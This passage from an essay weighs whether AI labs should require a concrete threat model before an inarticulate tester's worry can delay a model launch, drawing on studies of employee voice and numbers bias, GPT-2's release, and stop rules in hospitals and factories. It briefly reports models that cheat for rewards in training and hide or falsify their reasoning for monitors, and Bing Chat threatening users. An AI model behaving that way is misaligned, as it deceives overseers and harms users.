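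*To speak up effectively or often?* argues that peers and managers judge the quality of what someone says partly by its reasoning and feasibility, and that people whose contributions seem poor get lower ratings the more often they speak. A tester who can't explain a worry would score badly on reasoning, so repeating it could lower the tester's ratings without making managers more likely to act on it.

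A good relationship with the boss may not help much either. University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* reports on research into prohibitive voice, which means objecting to how things are done or raising a concern about risk. Employees with a strong relationship with their leader did not raise such concerns more often, and leaders were not more receptive to them, though the researchers had expected both. A head of research who is friendly with the testers should not assume that they would mention a worry, or that friendship would make it easier to accept.

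### The preference for options that look better in numbers

Even a manager who respects the speaker has to compare the concern with the case for launching, and much of that case usually comes in numbers. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments, with more than 23,000 participants, on how numbers affect such comparisons.

Participants typically chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly decided which attribute appeared as a number and which appeared in words, icons or a bar graph, and tried to keep the information the same. In one experiment, participants decided which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance through the ranks and the other more likely to stay at the company. When only the chance of advancement appeared as a number, 44.2% chose the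 engineer more likely to advance, compared with 21.8% when only the chance of staying appeared as a number.

The results of six of the experiments were similar:

| Choice | Option counted | Chosen when its strength was a number | Chosen when its weakness was a number | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Higher rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Summer intern | Better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
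| Conference site | Better connected | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Promotion | More likely to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Paid hiring task | Better math score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity (US national sample) | Better finance score | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation. They report several of the effects as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Cohen's h was 0.245 in the hiring task, between 0.35 and 0.38 for the hotel, intern and conference choices, and 0.623 for the charity choice.

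In the promotion experiment, the effect appeared even when the researchers told participants exactly which number each phrase stood for, such as "almost certain" for 95%, so confusion about the words does not fully explain it. The main cause seems to be that numbers are easier to compare. In another experiment, people chose between two park projects, one with a higher benefit to the community and the other more efficient. When the scores were easy to compare, such as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial project when benefit was given as a number, compared with 75.0% when efficiency was. With awkward fractions such as 51/68 and 23/92, the advantage disappeared (72.7% compared with 78.4%).

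In the national charity experiment, people who did better on a short test of numerical understanding showed the effect about as much as others. People who felt more comfortable with numbers showed it more, by about 10 percentage points for each extra point on a six-point scale of comfort.

The preference for numbers does harm only when the number describes the less useful attribute. In the paid task, participants hired a real worker and earned a bonus for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. Math scores predicted trivia scores better than scores from a game about angles, so participants who saw the math scores as numbers tended to choose well. Those who saw the angles scores as numbers earned about 6% less.

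### A measured benefit against an unmeasured worry

A manager deciding whether to launch a new model may know that users return to it more often and that an experienced tester thinks something is off. Launching looks better on the measured attribute, so quantification fixation would tilt the decision towards it.

The comparison with the experiments is imperfect, because Chang and colleagues gave participants about the same information in either form, while a tester's remark contains less information about size and probability than a good measurement does. A manager therefore has a legitimate reason to give the measurement some extra weight. The experiments suggest that the manager will probably give it still more weight for a bad reason, that the number is easier to use.

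The manager may not notice this. In a follow-up experiment about restaurants, the researchers asked people whether cost or travel time was more important. About three-quarters chose cost, regardless of which one they had seen as a number. Similarly, a manager could sincerely say that safety matters more than growth and still choose the option with the better growth figures.

Managers could try to put both sides of the decision in the same form. In the promotion experiment, choices did not differ significantly between people who saw both attributes as numbers and people who saw both in words. A lab could describe its test results in words, so that managers compare "users come back slightly more often" with "two experienced testers think its tone is wrong". In their GPT-4o decision, OpenAI's managers had to weigh A/B test results against concerns expressed only in words.

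The alternative is to give the worry a number, as the American nurses did. If a lab has checked such scores against later events, managers can know what a given score means. Without that record, a number could do harm, because a tester pressed for a probability may say 5% just because it sounds modest, and a manager may then treat that guess as a small measured risk.

According to Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers*, Chang and colleagues advise people who can't quantify one side of a choice to stress its magnitude. This is good advice for a doctor explaining quality of life to a patient, but it is less helpful to a tester who doesn't know how large the harm would be. The tester can still say how unusual the model's behavior seems compared with earlier versions.

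None of the main experiments involved a safety decision. Most participants were online workers who spent a few minutes alone on a hypothetical choice, whereas a launch decision usually involves a group and much more time. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the effect might disappear or reverse in moral decisions, where people may find it distasteful to rely on numbers. Managers might therefore give the tester's words more weight if they saw a launch as a question of whether people would die. But OpenAI's managers seem to have treated the GPT-4o launch as a product decision, which would make them more like the participants choosing a hotel.

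### The safety researchers OpenAI fired

Punishment ranked fourth among the consequences people feared in Milliken and colleagues' interviews, but one well-known case can make that fear more common. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they accused the company of using pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

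Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, Korbak as the technical contact for the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. According to Balesni, OpenAI said in the exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

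OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The three had written to OpenAI's safety leaders, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

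Neither side had proved its account when NPR published its report on 9 October. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know what information each person had handled, what the policies required, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same things. Even proof of a violation would not fully establish the company's motive, because a company can have a valid reason to fire someone and also be glad to lose a critic.

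The case also doesn't show that OpenAI punishes people for vague concerns, since all three could explain their views clearly. It matters here mainly for its effect on the people who still work there. The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking, and Wang wrote that people at OpenAI would conclude that they "could be next". Wang was a party to the dispute, but her prediction is plausible, since Milliken and colleagues found that people learned to keep quiet partly by watching what happened to others.

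This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who cannot see the evidence have to guess which conversations are safe, whatever protection the law gives whistleblowers. The uncertainty may be worst for someone who cannot yet articulate a concern, because talking with outside specialists is one way to work out what it is. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing details of the dismissals, but it could still give staff clear examples of what they may discuss with an outside evaluator.

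### Staff who think executives are out of touch

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Multiple employees of leading AI companies said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and some feared executives would put profit first.

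In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

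Two dozen sources cannot show how common these views are among thousands of employees, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Mills does not report whether the employees who found executives out of touch had told them so. The executives might not have heard the concerns, might have discounted them, or might have listened and disagreed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders have publicly warned about the risks themselves, so part of the dispute is probably about how much to do about them.

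Many of the worries in the article are stated fairly clearly. Researchers described models that cheat to earn rewards in training, and models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. If executives are discounting these concerns, vagueness can't be the only reason.

Similar complaints appeared more than two years earlier. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI, which spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Some lab employees privately told Gladstone that security was weak or that their lab was lax about safety. According to Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, many of them thought they would lose their influence over future decisions if they went public. Milliken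 and colleagues' interviewees similarly feared that people known as troublemakers would lose the trust and cooperation they needed to get anything done.

### How far the findings carry over to AI labs

Most research on voice and silence comes from workplaces other than AI organizations. Burris studied restaurants and students, and Milliken and colleagues interviewed people taking evening business classes. The high-tech company that Detert and Edmondson studied is the closest match, but its staff covered every function, and most were probably not researchers.

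Lab employees also seem more outspoken than the people in these studies. NPR reported that more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for a way to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Signing a group letter is different from telling one's manager that a model feels wrong, but the letter suggests that Milliken and colleagues' figures for silence would be a poor guide to AI labs.

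Model testers have less reason to keep quiet than most employees, because a lab pays them to report what they notice. GPT-4o's testers reported their unease. The rule about data and solutions is more likely to silence someone outside the testing team, such as an engineer who sees something odd while fixing a server and assumes the specialists already know. In about three-quarters of the cases where interviewees in Milliken and colleagues' study stayed silent, they thought their colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it.

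Making employees more confident may not solve this. Edmondson notes that people are more willing to speak when they are confident in their knowledge, but that confidence doesn't always mean an idea is good. Kahneman and Klein argued that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, so a lab that hears mainly from confident people may miss well-founded concerns. Edmondson cites research in US manufacturing and service companies by Enno Siemsen and colleagues, which found that people who lacked confidence were more willing to speak where they felt psychologically safe, meaning that they did not expect to be punished or embarrassed for it.

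Many managers at AI labs are researchers themselves, which could help or hurt. Researchers know that a discovery often starts as a hunch, and they may be better than other managers at questioning a tester until the hunch is testable. But the engineering managers on the Challenger teleconference also had technical training, and they still asked Boisjoly for numbers he didn't have. People who work with benchmark scores every day are also likely to be comfortable with numbers, and in Chang and colleagues' charity experiment, such people showed the strongest preference for quantified options.

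The preference for numbers therefore seems the most likely of these findings to apply in a lab. Burris's results are less certain to apply, because labs hire some people specifically to find fault with models, and managers may not see their criticism as disloyal. Labs could test both by giving their own managers an invented launch file that randomly presents a tester's worry in words or as a score, with or without a proposed fix, and comparing how many managers in each group decide to delay the launch.

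## The case for requiring a concrete threat model, and the replies

Managers who discount vague concerns may be biased, but there are also good arguments for asking people to spell out what they fear. A lab could even require a concrete threat model before a concern can delay a launch.

### Mechanism, measurement and remedy

A manager who asks for "something concrete" may want a mechanism (how the harm would happen), a measurement (how likely or how bad it is) or a remedy (what to do about it). People often have some of these without the others. Roger Boisjoly could explain how a cold O-ring would fail, and Thiokol proposed waiting for warmer weather, but he couldn't quantify the risk. An American nurse who scored a worry at 4 gave a measurement without having to say what was wrong with the patient. A tester who asks to keep the old version for another week is proposing a remedy but may have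 neither a mechanism nor a measurement.

A threat model describes how a harm would occur and how severe it would be. It doesn't have to include a remedy, though managers often ask for both at once.

### Whether anyone can test a vague concern

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company builds evaluations from measurement goals, "often guided by a threat model". If a tester suspects that training on thumbs-up data has made a model flatter users, colleagues can write conversations in which a user says something delusional and count how often the model agrees. If the tester says only that the model feels off, it is hard to think of a result that would prove them wrong, so nobody knows when a hold on the release should end.

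A lab can still test a vague concern, though it learns less. Suppose a second tester, who hasn't heard about the concern, sees 20 pairs of unlabeled responses, each with one from the old version and one from the new, and picks the one in each pair that bothers them more. Someone choosing at random would pick the new version 15 or more times only about 2% of the time. A score that high wouldn't show that the new version was harmful, but it would suggest that the first tester had noticed something real. The lab could then look for a mechanism in the responses the second tester picked. The neonatal nurses could name their cues only after researchers had taken them through particular cases, so requiring them to name the cues first would have excluded what they knew.

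A hold can also have an end date, in which case it ends whether or not anyone has settled the question.

### Concerns raised out of rivalry

Teams in a lab compete for computing power and launch dates. Someone whose project lost out could say a rival team's model feels wrong, and nobody could prove the feeling was fake. A threat model takes work to write, and other people can check its steps, so it is harder to misuse against a rival.

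But the requirement filters for skill more than for honesty. It lets through an ambitious person who can write a plausible threat model for almost any system, and it stops an honest tester who has a real worry but can't explain it. Keeping a record of who raised each concern and what came of it would probably work better, because someone who objected only to rivals' launches would eventually stand out. The people who want to launch have interests too, and they can say a system seems fine as easily as a tester can say it seems off.

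### Opposing intuitions

If one experienced tester dislikes a model and another likes it, a manager who decides that the two opinions cancel out and goes by the test results is assuming that a tester's approval is as informative as a tester's unease. That was not true of the Flemish doctors, whose unease was strong evidence even though its absence was very weak evidence. If two such doctors saw the same child, made independent errors, and only one of them felt uneasy, their opinions would not cancel out, since a rough calculation still gives a combined likelihood ratio of about 17.

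The argument is stronger when the feared catastrophe has never happened before. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If they are right, the intuitions of worried and unworried experts should both count for little. But demanding a measurement wouldn't settle the experts' disagreement, because nobody has the data to make one. They would have to compare the mechanisms they have in mind.

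### False alarms and the staged release of GPT-2

False alarms cost a lab money and keep useful products from people who want them. They can also make people less likely to listen to the next warning. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but it also argues that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable when the possible harm is severe.

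The usual example of excessive caution is GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, says the company was at first unsure how to characterize the risk of disinformation. So OpenAI could roughly describe how each harm might happen but had little idea how likely or serious it was.

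According to CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was trying to create hype and complained that withholding the model made its work harder to check. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision.

The feared misuse didn't appear during those nine months, at least in public. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no sign of it happening on a large scale. They warned that they could not rule out misuse by skilled groups, such as those backed by governments, because such groups are hard to observe. By 2025 OpenAI was describing its handling of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution".

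Jack Clark, who helped make the decision and later moved to Anthropic, has come to share some of the critics' doubts. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) writes that every misuse OpenAI listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better models released far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. OpenAI failed to predict what Clark considers probably the most disruptive use, churning out low-grade content to make money. He thinks the company should have done more experiments. A study comparing synthetic news articles with real ones had helped ground the discussion, but OpenAI had no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. He also suspects that fewer groups would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because some of them wanted to prove the company wrong.

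Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 report, still defends the decision. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports his argument that OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts thanked the company. He objected to OpenAI's later account because it seemed to set a burden of proof in which "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on them.

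There were reasons to take GPT-2 seriously in February 2019. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* cites the model's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a long passage. GPT-2 scored 8.6 on a measure where lower is better and people score about 1 or 2. OpenAI reported a score of 99 for the previous best model.

The delay also gave OpenAI some of the evidence it had lacked. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes research at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI also learned that software for detecting synthetic text was at most about 95% accurate, and would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful. If OpenAI had required measurements before holding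 anything back, it would have released the full model before it had these figures.

Clark and Brundage are partly talking about different things. Clark mostly criticizes how confidently OpenAI predicted particular harms in public, while Brundage defends the choice to go slowly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, warns in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* against concluding that OpenAI "looked silly" without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake. The nine months of caution probably did little financial harm, since the model cost roughly $50,000 to train, by an estimate Clark cites.

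The damage to credibility lasted longer. In 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos, this time with concrete evidence of danger. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had kept it back for four months for safety (Constantin 2026, *“I take responsibility”*). But when Anthropic released a version with guardrails, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company had "played the media like a fiddle", and reminded readers of 2019.

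Critics of vague warnings can fairly say that OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 made later warnings easier to dismiss. But Anthropic faced the same suspicion even though it had both a mechanism and a measurement to support its warning. Both companies also announced the danger publicly. A lab that quietly holds a model for two weeks risks much less public credibility, though its staff may lose patience if this happens often.

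### Justifying a stop to other people

A manager who delays a launch has to explain the decision to executives, customers and perhaps investors. "A tester felt uneasy" sounds weak beside a missed revenue target. With only that reason, the manager would also find it hard to show that they would have treated another team's model the same way. An explanation of how the model could cause harm gives other people something to examine and dispute.

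A manager can also justify a stop by citing a procedure. Suppose a lab's policy is to hold a launch for two days when two experienced testers object independently, and the lab found a fault during half of its past holds. An executive can judge whether that policy is worth the delay without knowing what is wrong with the current model. The manager would need a better explanation to delay the launch for three months.

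Requiring staff to write down a threat model creates a problem because lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing. Casper and colleagues quote guidance by attorneys at FindLaw, a legal information website. It describes an engineer who notices a potential liability in a design and emails a supervisor about it. That email may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. If a lab won't act without a written threat model and its lawyers discourage people from writing one, a worried employee has no safe way to raise a concern.

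### Telling engineers what to fix

Engineers who know only that something is off don't know what to fix. They might spend a month retraining the model without removing the fault. If they know that user ratings are weakening the main reward signal, they can change how much the ratings count. OpenAI also argues that quantifying risks helps it decide what to research first.

Engineers need to know what causes a problem before they can repair a model, but a lab can withhold the model without repairing it. For example, OpenAI handled the GPT-4o update by returning users to the previous version.

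Engineers who rely on a mechanism guessed in advance can also end up guarding against the wrong threat. After two years of selling access to its language models, OpenAI reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". Engineers who had prepared only for the misuse OpenAI first feared would have missed much of it.

### How far each argument goes

The six arguments don't all support the same demand:

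| Argument | Mechanism | Measurement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone must be able to test the concern | Yes | No | No |
| People could invent concerns to hurt rivals | Partly | Yes | No |
| Opposing intuitions cancel out | Partly | Yes | No |
| False alarms are costly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Managers must justify a stop | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Engineers need to know what to fix | Yes | Partly | No |

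The need for testing doesn't justify demanding a measurement in advance, because the test would produce the measurement. The arguments that do support measurement don't require measuring the danger itself, since a record of how often the tester's past worries were right would help a manager spot abuse, weigh conflicting opinions and estimate the chance of a false alarm.

There is almost no reason to require the person who raises a concern to propose a remedy as well. Engineers who understand the mechanism behind the concern can look for a remedy themselves. Managers may want to know how a pause in the work will end, but an end date gives them most of what they need.

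The arguments for requiring a concrete threat model are strong when a lab is deciding whether to redesign or abandon an AI model, but much weaker when it is deciding whether to spend two days investigating a concern.

### Wei Dai on legible and illegible problems

Requiring a threat model could also affect which dangers remain at launch. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot. Dai treats this division as a simplification, since problems can be more or less legible.

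Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a problem they understand remains open. Suppose a lab's leaders know of three unsolved problems but can't see two others. While any of the three is open, the lab waits, and people have time to discover the other two. Once researchers solve the three, the lab deploys its AI with two serious problems left. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little good or even cause harm, because it brings deployment forward, and that making illegible problems legible would be more valuable.

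Dai acknowledges a counterargument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that researchers may have to solve legible problems first to gain the skills they need for less legible ones. For example, learning to align today's models might be a step towards aligning much more powerful ones.

An illegible problem differs from an inarticulate concern. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's follow-up post, lists worries that Dai has written about for years, such as that power granted by AI will corrupt human values. Dai can articulate these worries but thinks the relevant people don't understand them or don't take them seriously. GPT-4o's testers, as far as anyone knows, could not explain their worry even to themselves. If only a threat model that leaders find convincing could stop a launch, neither kind of worry would stop one.

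In the follow-up, Dai suggests persuading leaders that important problems they can't see probably exist, so that they stop basing major decisions on legible problems alone. This is a sensible reason for general caution, but it applies equally to every launch, so it can't help a lab choose which one to delay. A good tester's unease differs from one version to the next, so a lab can use it to make that choice.

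### Whether leaders stop for problems they understand

Several commenters on Dai's post rejected its premise. One called it "the halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another thought competitive pressure would lead companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai replied that the argument could be limited to problems that are likely to prevent deployment. The narrower argument is logically sound, but it is still unclear how many such problems there are.

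*An Alien Mind*, a recent essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the critics some support. Pachocki (2026) writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also writes that OpenAI is focusing its research on AI that improves itself, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI is therefore still moving towards more powerful systems even though it understands the problem. But he also promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling when necessary, and calls for international coordination to slow development.

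Other cases are also mixed. Being able to explain a danger seems to improve the chance of stopping a launch, but it far from guarantees it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over faults it could name, and Anthropic held back Mythos when it could show what the model could do. But Boisjoly explained how the O-rings would fail and Challenger still flew, and the OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring could say exactly which safeguard worried them.

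If the critics are right about most labs, testers' difficulty in articulating their concerns explains much less about why those concerns get overruled. Training testers to write better threat models would seldom change a decision, and managers would often be using the demand for one as an excuse. Dropping the demand wouldn't achieve much either, because a manager who ships despite a danger they understand will also ship despite a tester's unexplained sense that something is wrong. The useful reforms would change who can stop a launch and what a company loses by going ahead.

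To find out whether it gives unexplained concerns too little weight, a lab could compare how often it delays launches for explained and unexplained concerns that later turn out to be about equally serious. No lab has published such a comparison.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face a similar choice when they consider regulating AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit to strong measures.

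Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting favors whoever controls the research. AI companies decide what to study and what to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Companies also fund or employ many of the academics who might investigate them. And researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capabilities.

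A company can therefore decline to investigate a risk and then truthfully say there is little evidence of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the related point that much of what developers know about their products is proprietary and that commercial considerations make it hard for them to share their risk assessments.

Casper and colleagues compare the demand for evidence to earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial and later regretted it. Green called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". They also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. These are good reasons to scrutinize the article, but they don't show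 that its argument is wrong. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp.

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence and the main burden they impose is paperwork.

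Clark is more worried about giving governments new powers, which he argues they rarely give back. He objects to using "safety" to justify oversight that well-developed threat models and quantitative risks don't yet support. This is a strong argument against a permanent licensing system but a weaker one against a reporting requirement, and Clark still thinks governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

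More recent statements from people who favor evidence-based policy are fairly close to this position. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) points out that evidence does not automatically inform policy, because policymaking is messy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that early measures may prove unnecessary, but also that waiting may leave society unprepared. It argues that carefully designed policy can speed up the science. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a government may require before the evidence arrives.

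The people who want to launch a model often control the lab's computing power and decide which evaluations to run. A manager who asks a worried tester for evidence should therefore find out whether the tester had any way to collect it. If not, the lab can give the tester computing time, access to the model and a colleague to help.

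## Rules in other fields that let an unexplained concern stop work

Some employers have rules for what happens when someone is worried but can't explain why. In many hospitals, a nurse who is worried about a patient can call an intensive care team to the bedside without giving any other reason, and at many airlines either pilot can make the crew abandon a landing. NASA and the US nuclear regulator give dissenters a formal hearing but expect them to put their reasons in writing.

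| Rule | Who may use it | What they must show | What follows automatically | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response team (hospitals) | Ward staff | An abnormal vital sign, or worry alone | A team comes to the bedside | The team and the patient's doctors |
| Martha's Rule (England) | Patients, families and staff | Worry that the patient is getting worse and nobody is responding | A different team reviews the patient | The reviewers and the patient's doctors |
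| Line-stop cord (Toyota) | Any worker on the line | Nothing | The line stops unless a team leader clears the call | The team leader |
| Go-around call (airlines) | Either pilot | Nothing | The crew abandons the landing | The captain |
| SUBSAFE (US Navy) | Nobody has to | Nothing, because the builders must show that the submarine is safe | Without the evidence, no certificate | The certifying officials |
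| Formal dissent (NASA) | Any team member | Written reasons | A more senior manager reviews the decision | That manager, with appeals up to the head of NASA |
| Differing professional opinion (US nuclear regulator) | Any employee | Written reasons | A panel examines the issue | A senior official, with one appeal |
| Stop-work authority (offshore drilling) | Everyone on the rig | A belief that the work is unsafe | The work stops | Supervisors |

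### Rapid response teams

Hospitals in Australia began using rapid response teams around 1990. Ward staff call the team when a vital sign such as breathing rate or blood pressure crosses a set limit. Many hospitals also let staff call the team solely because they are seriously worried about a patient.

The best-known test of the idea is the MERIT trial, which Hillman, Chen, Cretikos and colleagues (2005) reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*. They randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. After two months of baseline measurements, the first group trained staff for four months and then ran the system for six. The researchers counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care.

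Staff in the hospitals with the new teams called for emergency help 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of bad outcomes was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.86 without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. Deaths and cardiac arrests, counted separately, showed no clear difference either.

One likely reason is that staff often didn't use the rule. Staff had called the team for only 30% of patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly. Hospitals also differ so much that a trial of 23 may be too small to detect a real effect.

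Hospitals that used their medical emergency teams more have reported better results. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a single hospital that prepared its staff for 12 months, three times as long as the trial allowed. The team received 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, and long-term mortality was lower after it began work. Tobin and Santamaria (2012), in *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality*, found lower hospital mortality across a Melbourne health network once its teams had been running for two years. Another review, *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome*, cites a fall in bad outcomes when Dutch hospitals introduced such teams nationwide, and a randomized trial in which a nurse-led service reduced deaths.

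Most of this later evidence compares hospitals before and after they introduced a team, so any improvement might have happened without the team. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell over time across the two groups combined. Trials published up to 2020 haven't settled whether the teams help. These studies also count all calls, so they don't show what the calls made from worry alone achieved.

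### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in a London hospital in 2021. Her family had told staff they were worried, but staff did not listen. A coroner ruled the next year that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier, according to the BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England*. Under Martha's rule, patients, families and staff can ask a separate team for a rapid review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. Staff also ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse.

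NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026, 72% of them from families. Reviewers judged that 4,336 calls (32%) concerned a patient who was deteriorating. Of these, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist, and 1,930 led to some other change in treatment. Together those make up 19% of all calls.

Staff made 1,937 of the calls, and 60% of theirs concerned a real deterioration, compared with 29% of families' calls and 20% of patients'. Many of the calls that did not concern a real deterioration were still useful. In 3,340 of them, reviewers recorded a different clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a medication problem.

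Hospitals already use early warning scores, which combine vital signs into one number to show when staff should get help. Of the calls about real deterioration from June 2025 to March 2026, 2,255 came after staff had recorded a score. In 1,816 of these (81%), the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 69% of those patients then had a transfer or a change in treatment.

That comparison makes the scores look worse than they are. If a score is high and the ward responds, nobody needs to call, so the calls come mostly from cases the usual system missed. Reviewers may also change a treatment partly because someone complained. NHS England itself advises caution, and there is no comparison group, so the figures can't show how many lives the rule has saved.

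The call figures from English hospitals are better evidence on whether hospitals would be overwhelmed if anyone could demand a review. These hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month, and in March 2026 they received 1,180 calls, roughly one for every 1,270 admissions. Staff made only 156 of those calls across 216 hospital sites. That could mean staff usually get help in other ways, or that some don't feel free to go over a colleague's head.

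Use of Martha's Rule is still growing. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports a record 1,678 calls in July 2026 and more than 19,000 in total. Seven hospital trusts tried the rule in their emergency departments for about six months, received 69 calls and needed no extra clinical staff. The health service now plans to extend it to every emergency department by March 2028. The rule is also part of the standard contract that hospital trusts work under, according to Hill Dickinson's *The implementation of Martha’s Rule* (2026).

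A call gets the patient examined promptly by people who didn't make the original decision, but the caller doesn't get to choose the treatment. When the only grounds are a worry, an examination is much easier to grant than a choice of treatment.

### Toyota's line-stop cord

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a problem pulls a cord or, in newer plants, presses a button. A light and a chime alert the team leader, who has until the car reaches the end of that work station, often less than a minute, to deal with the problem. If the leader doesn't clear the call in time, that section of the line stops. Workers don't have to diagnose the fault, and most pulls don't stop the line.

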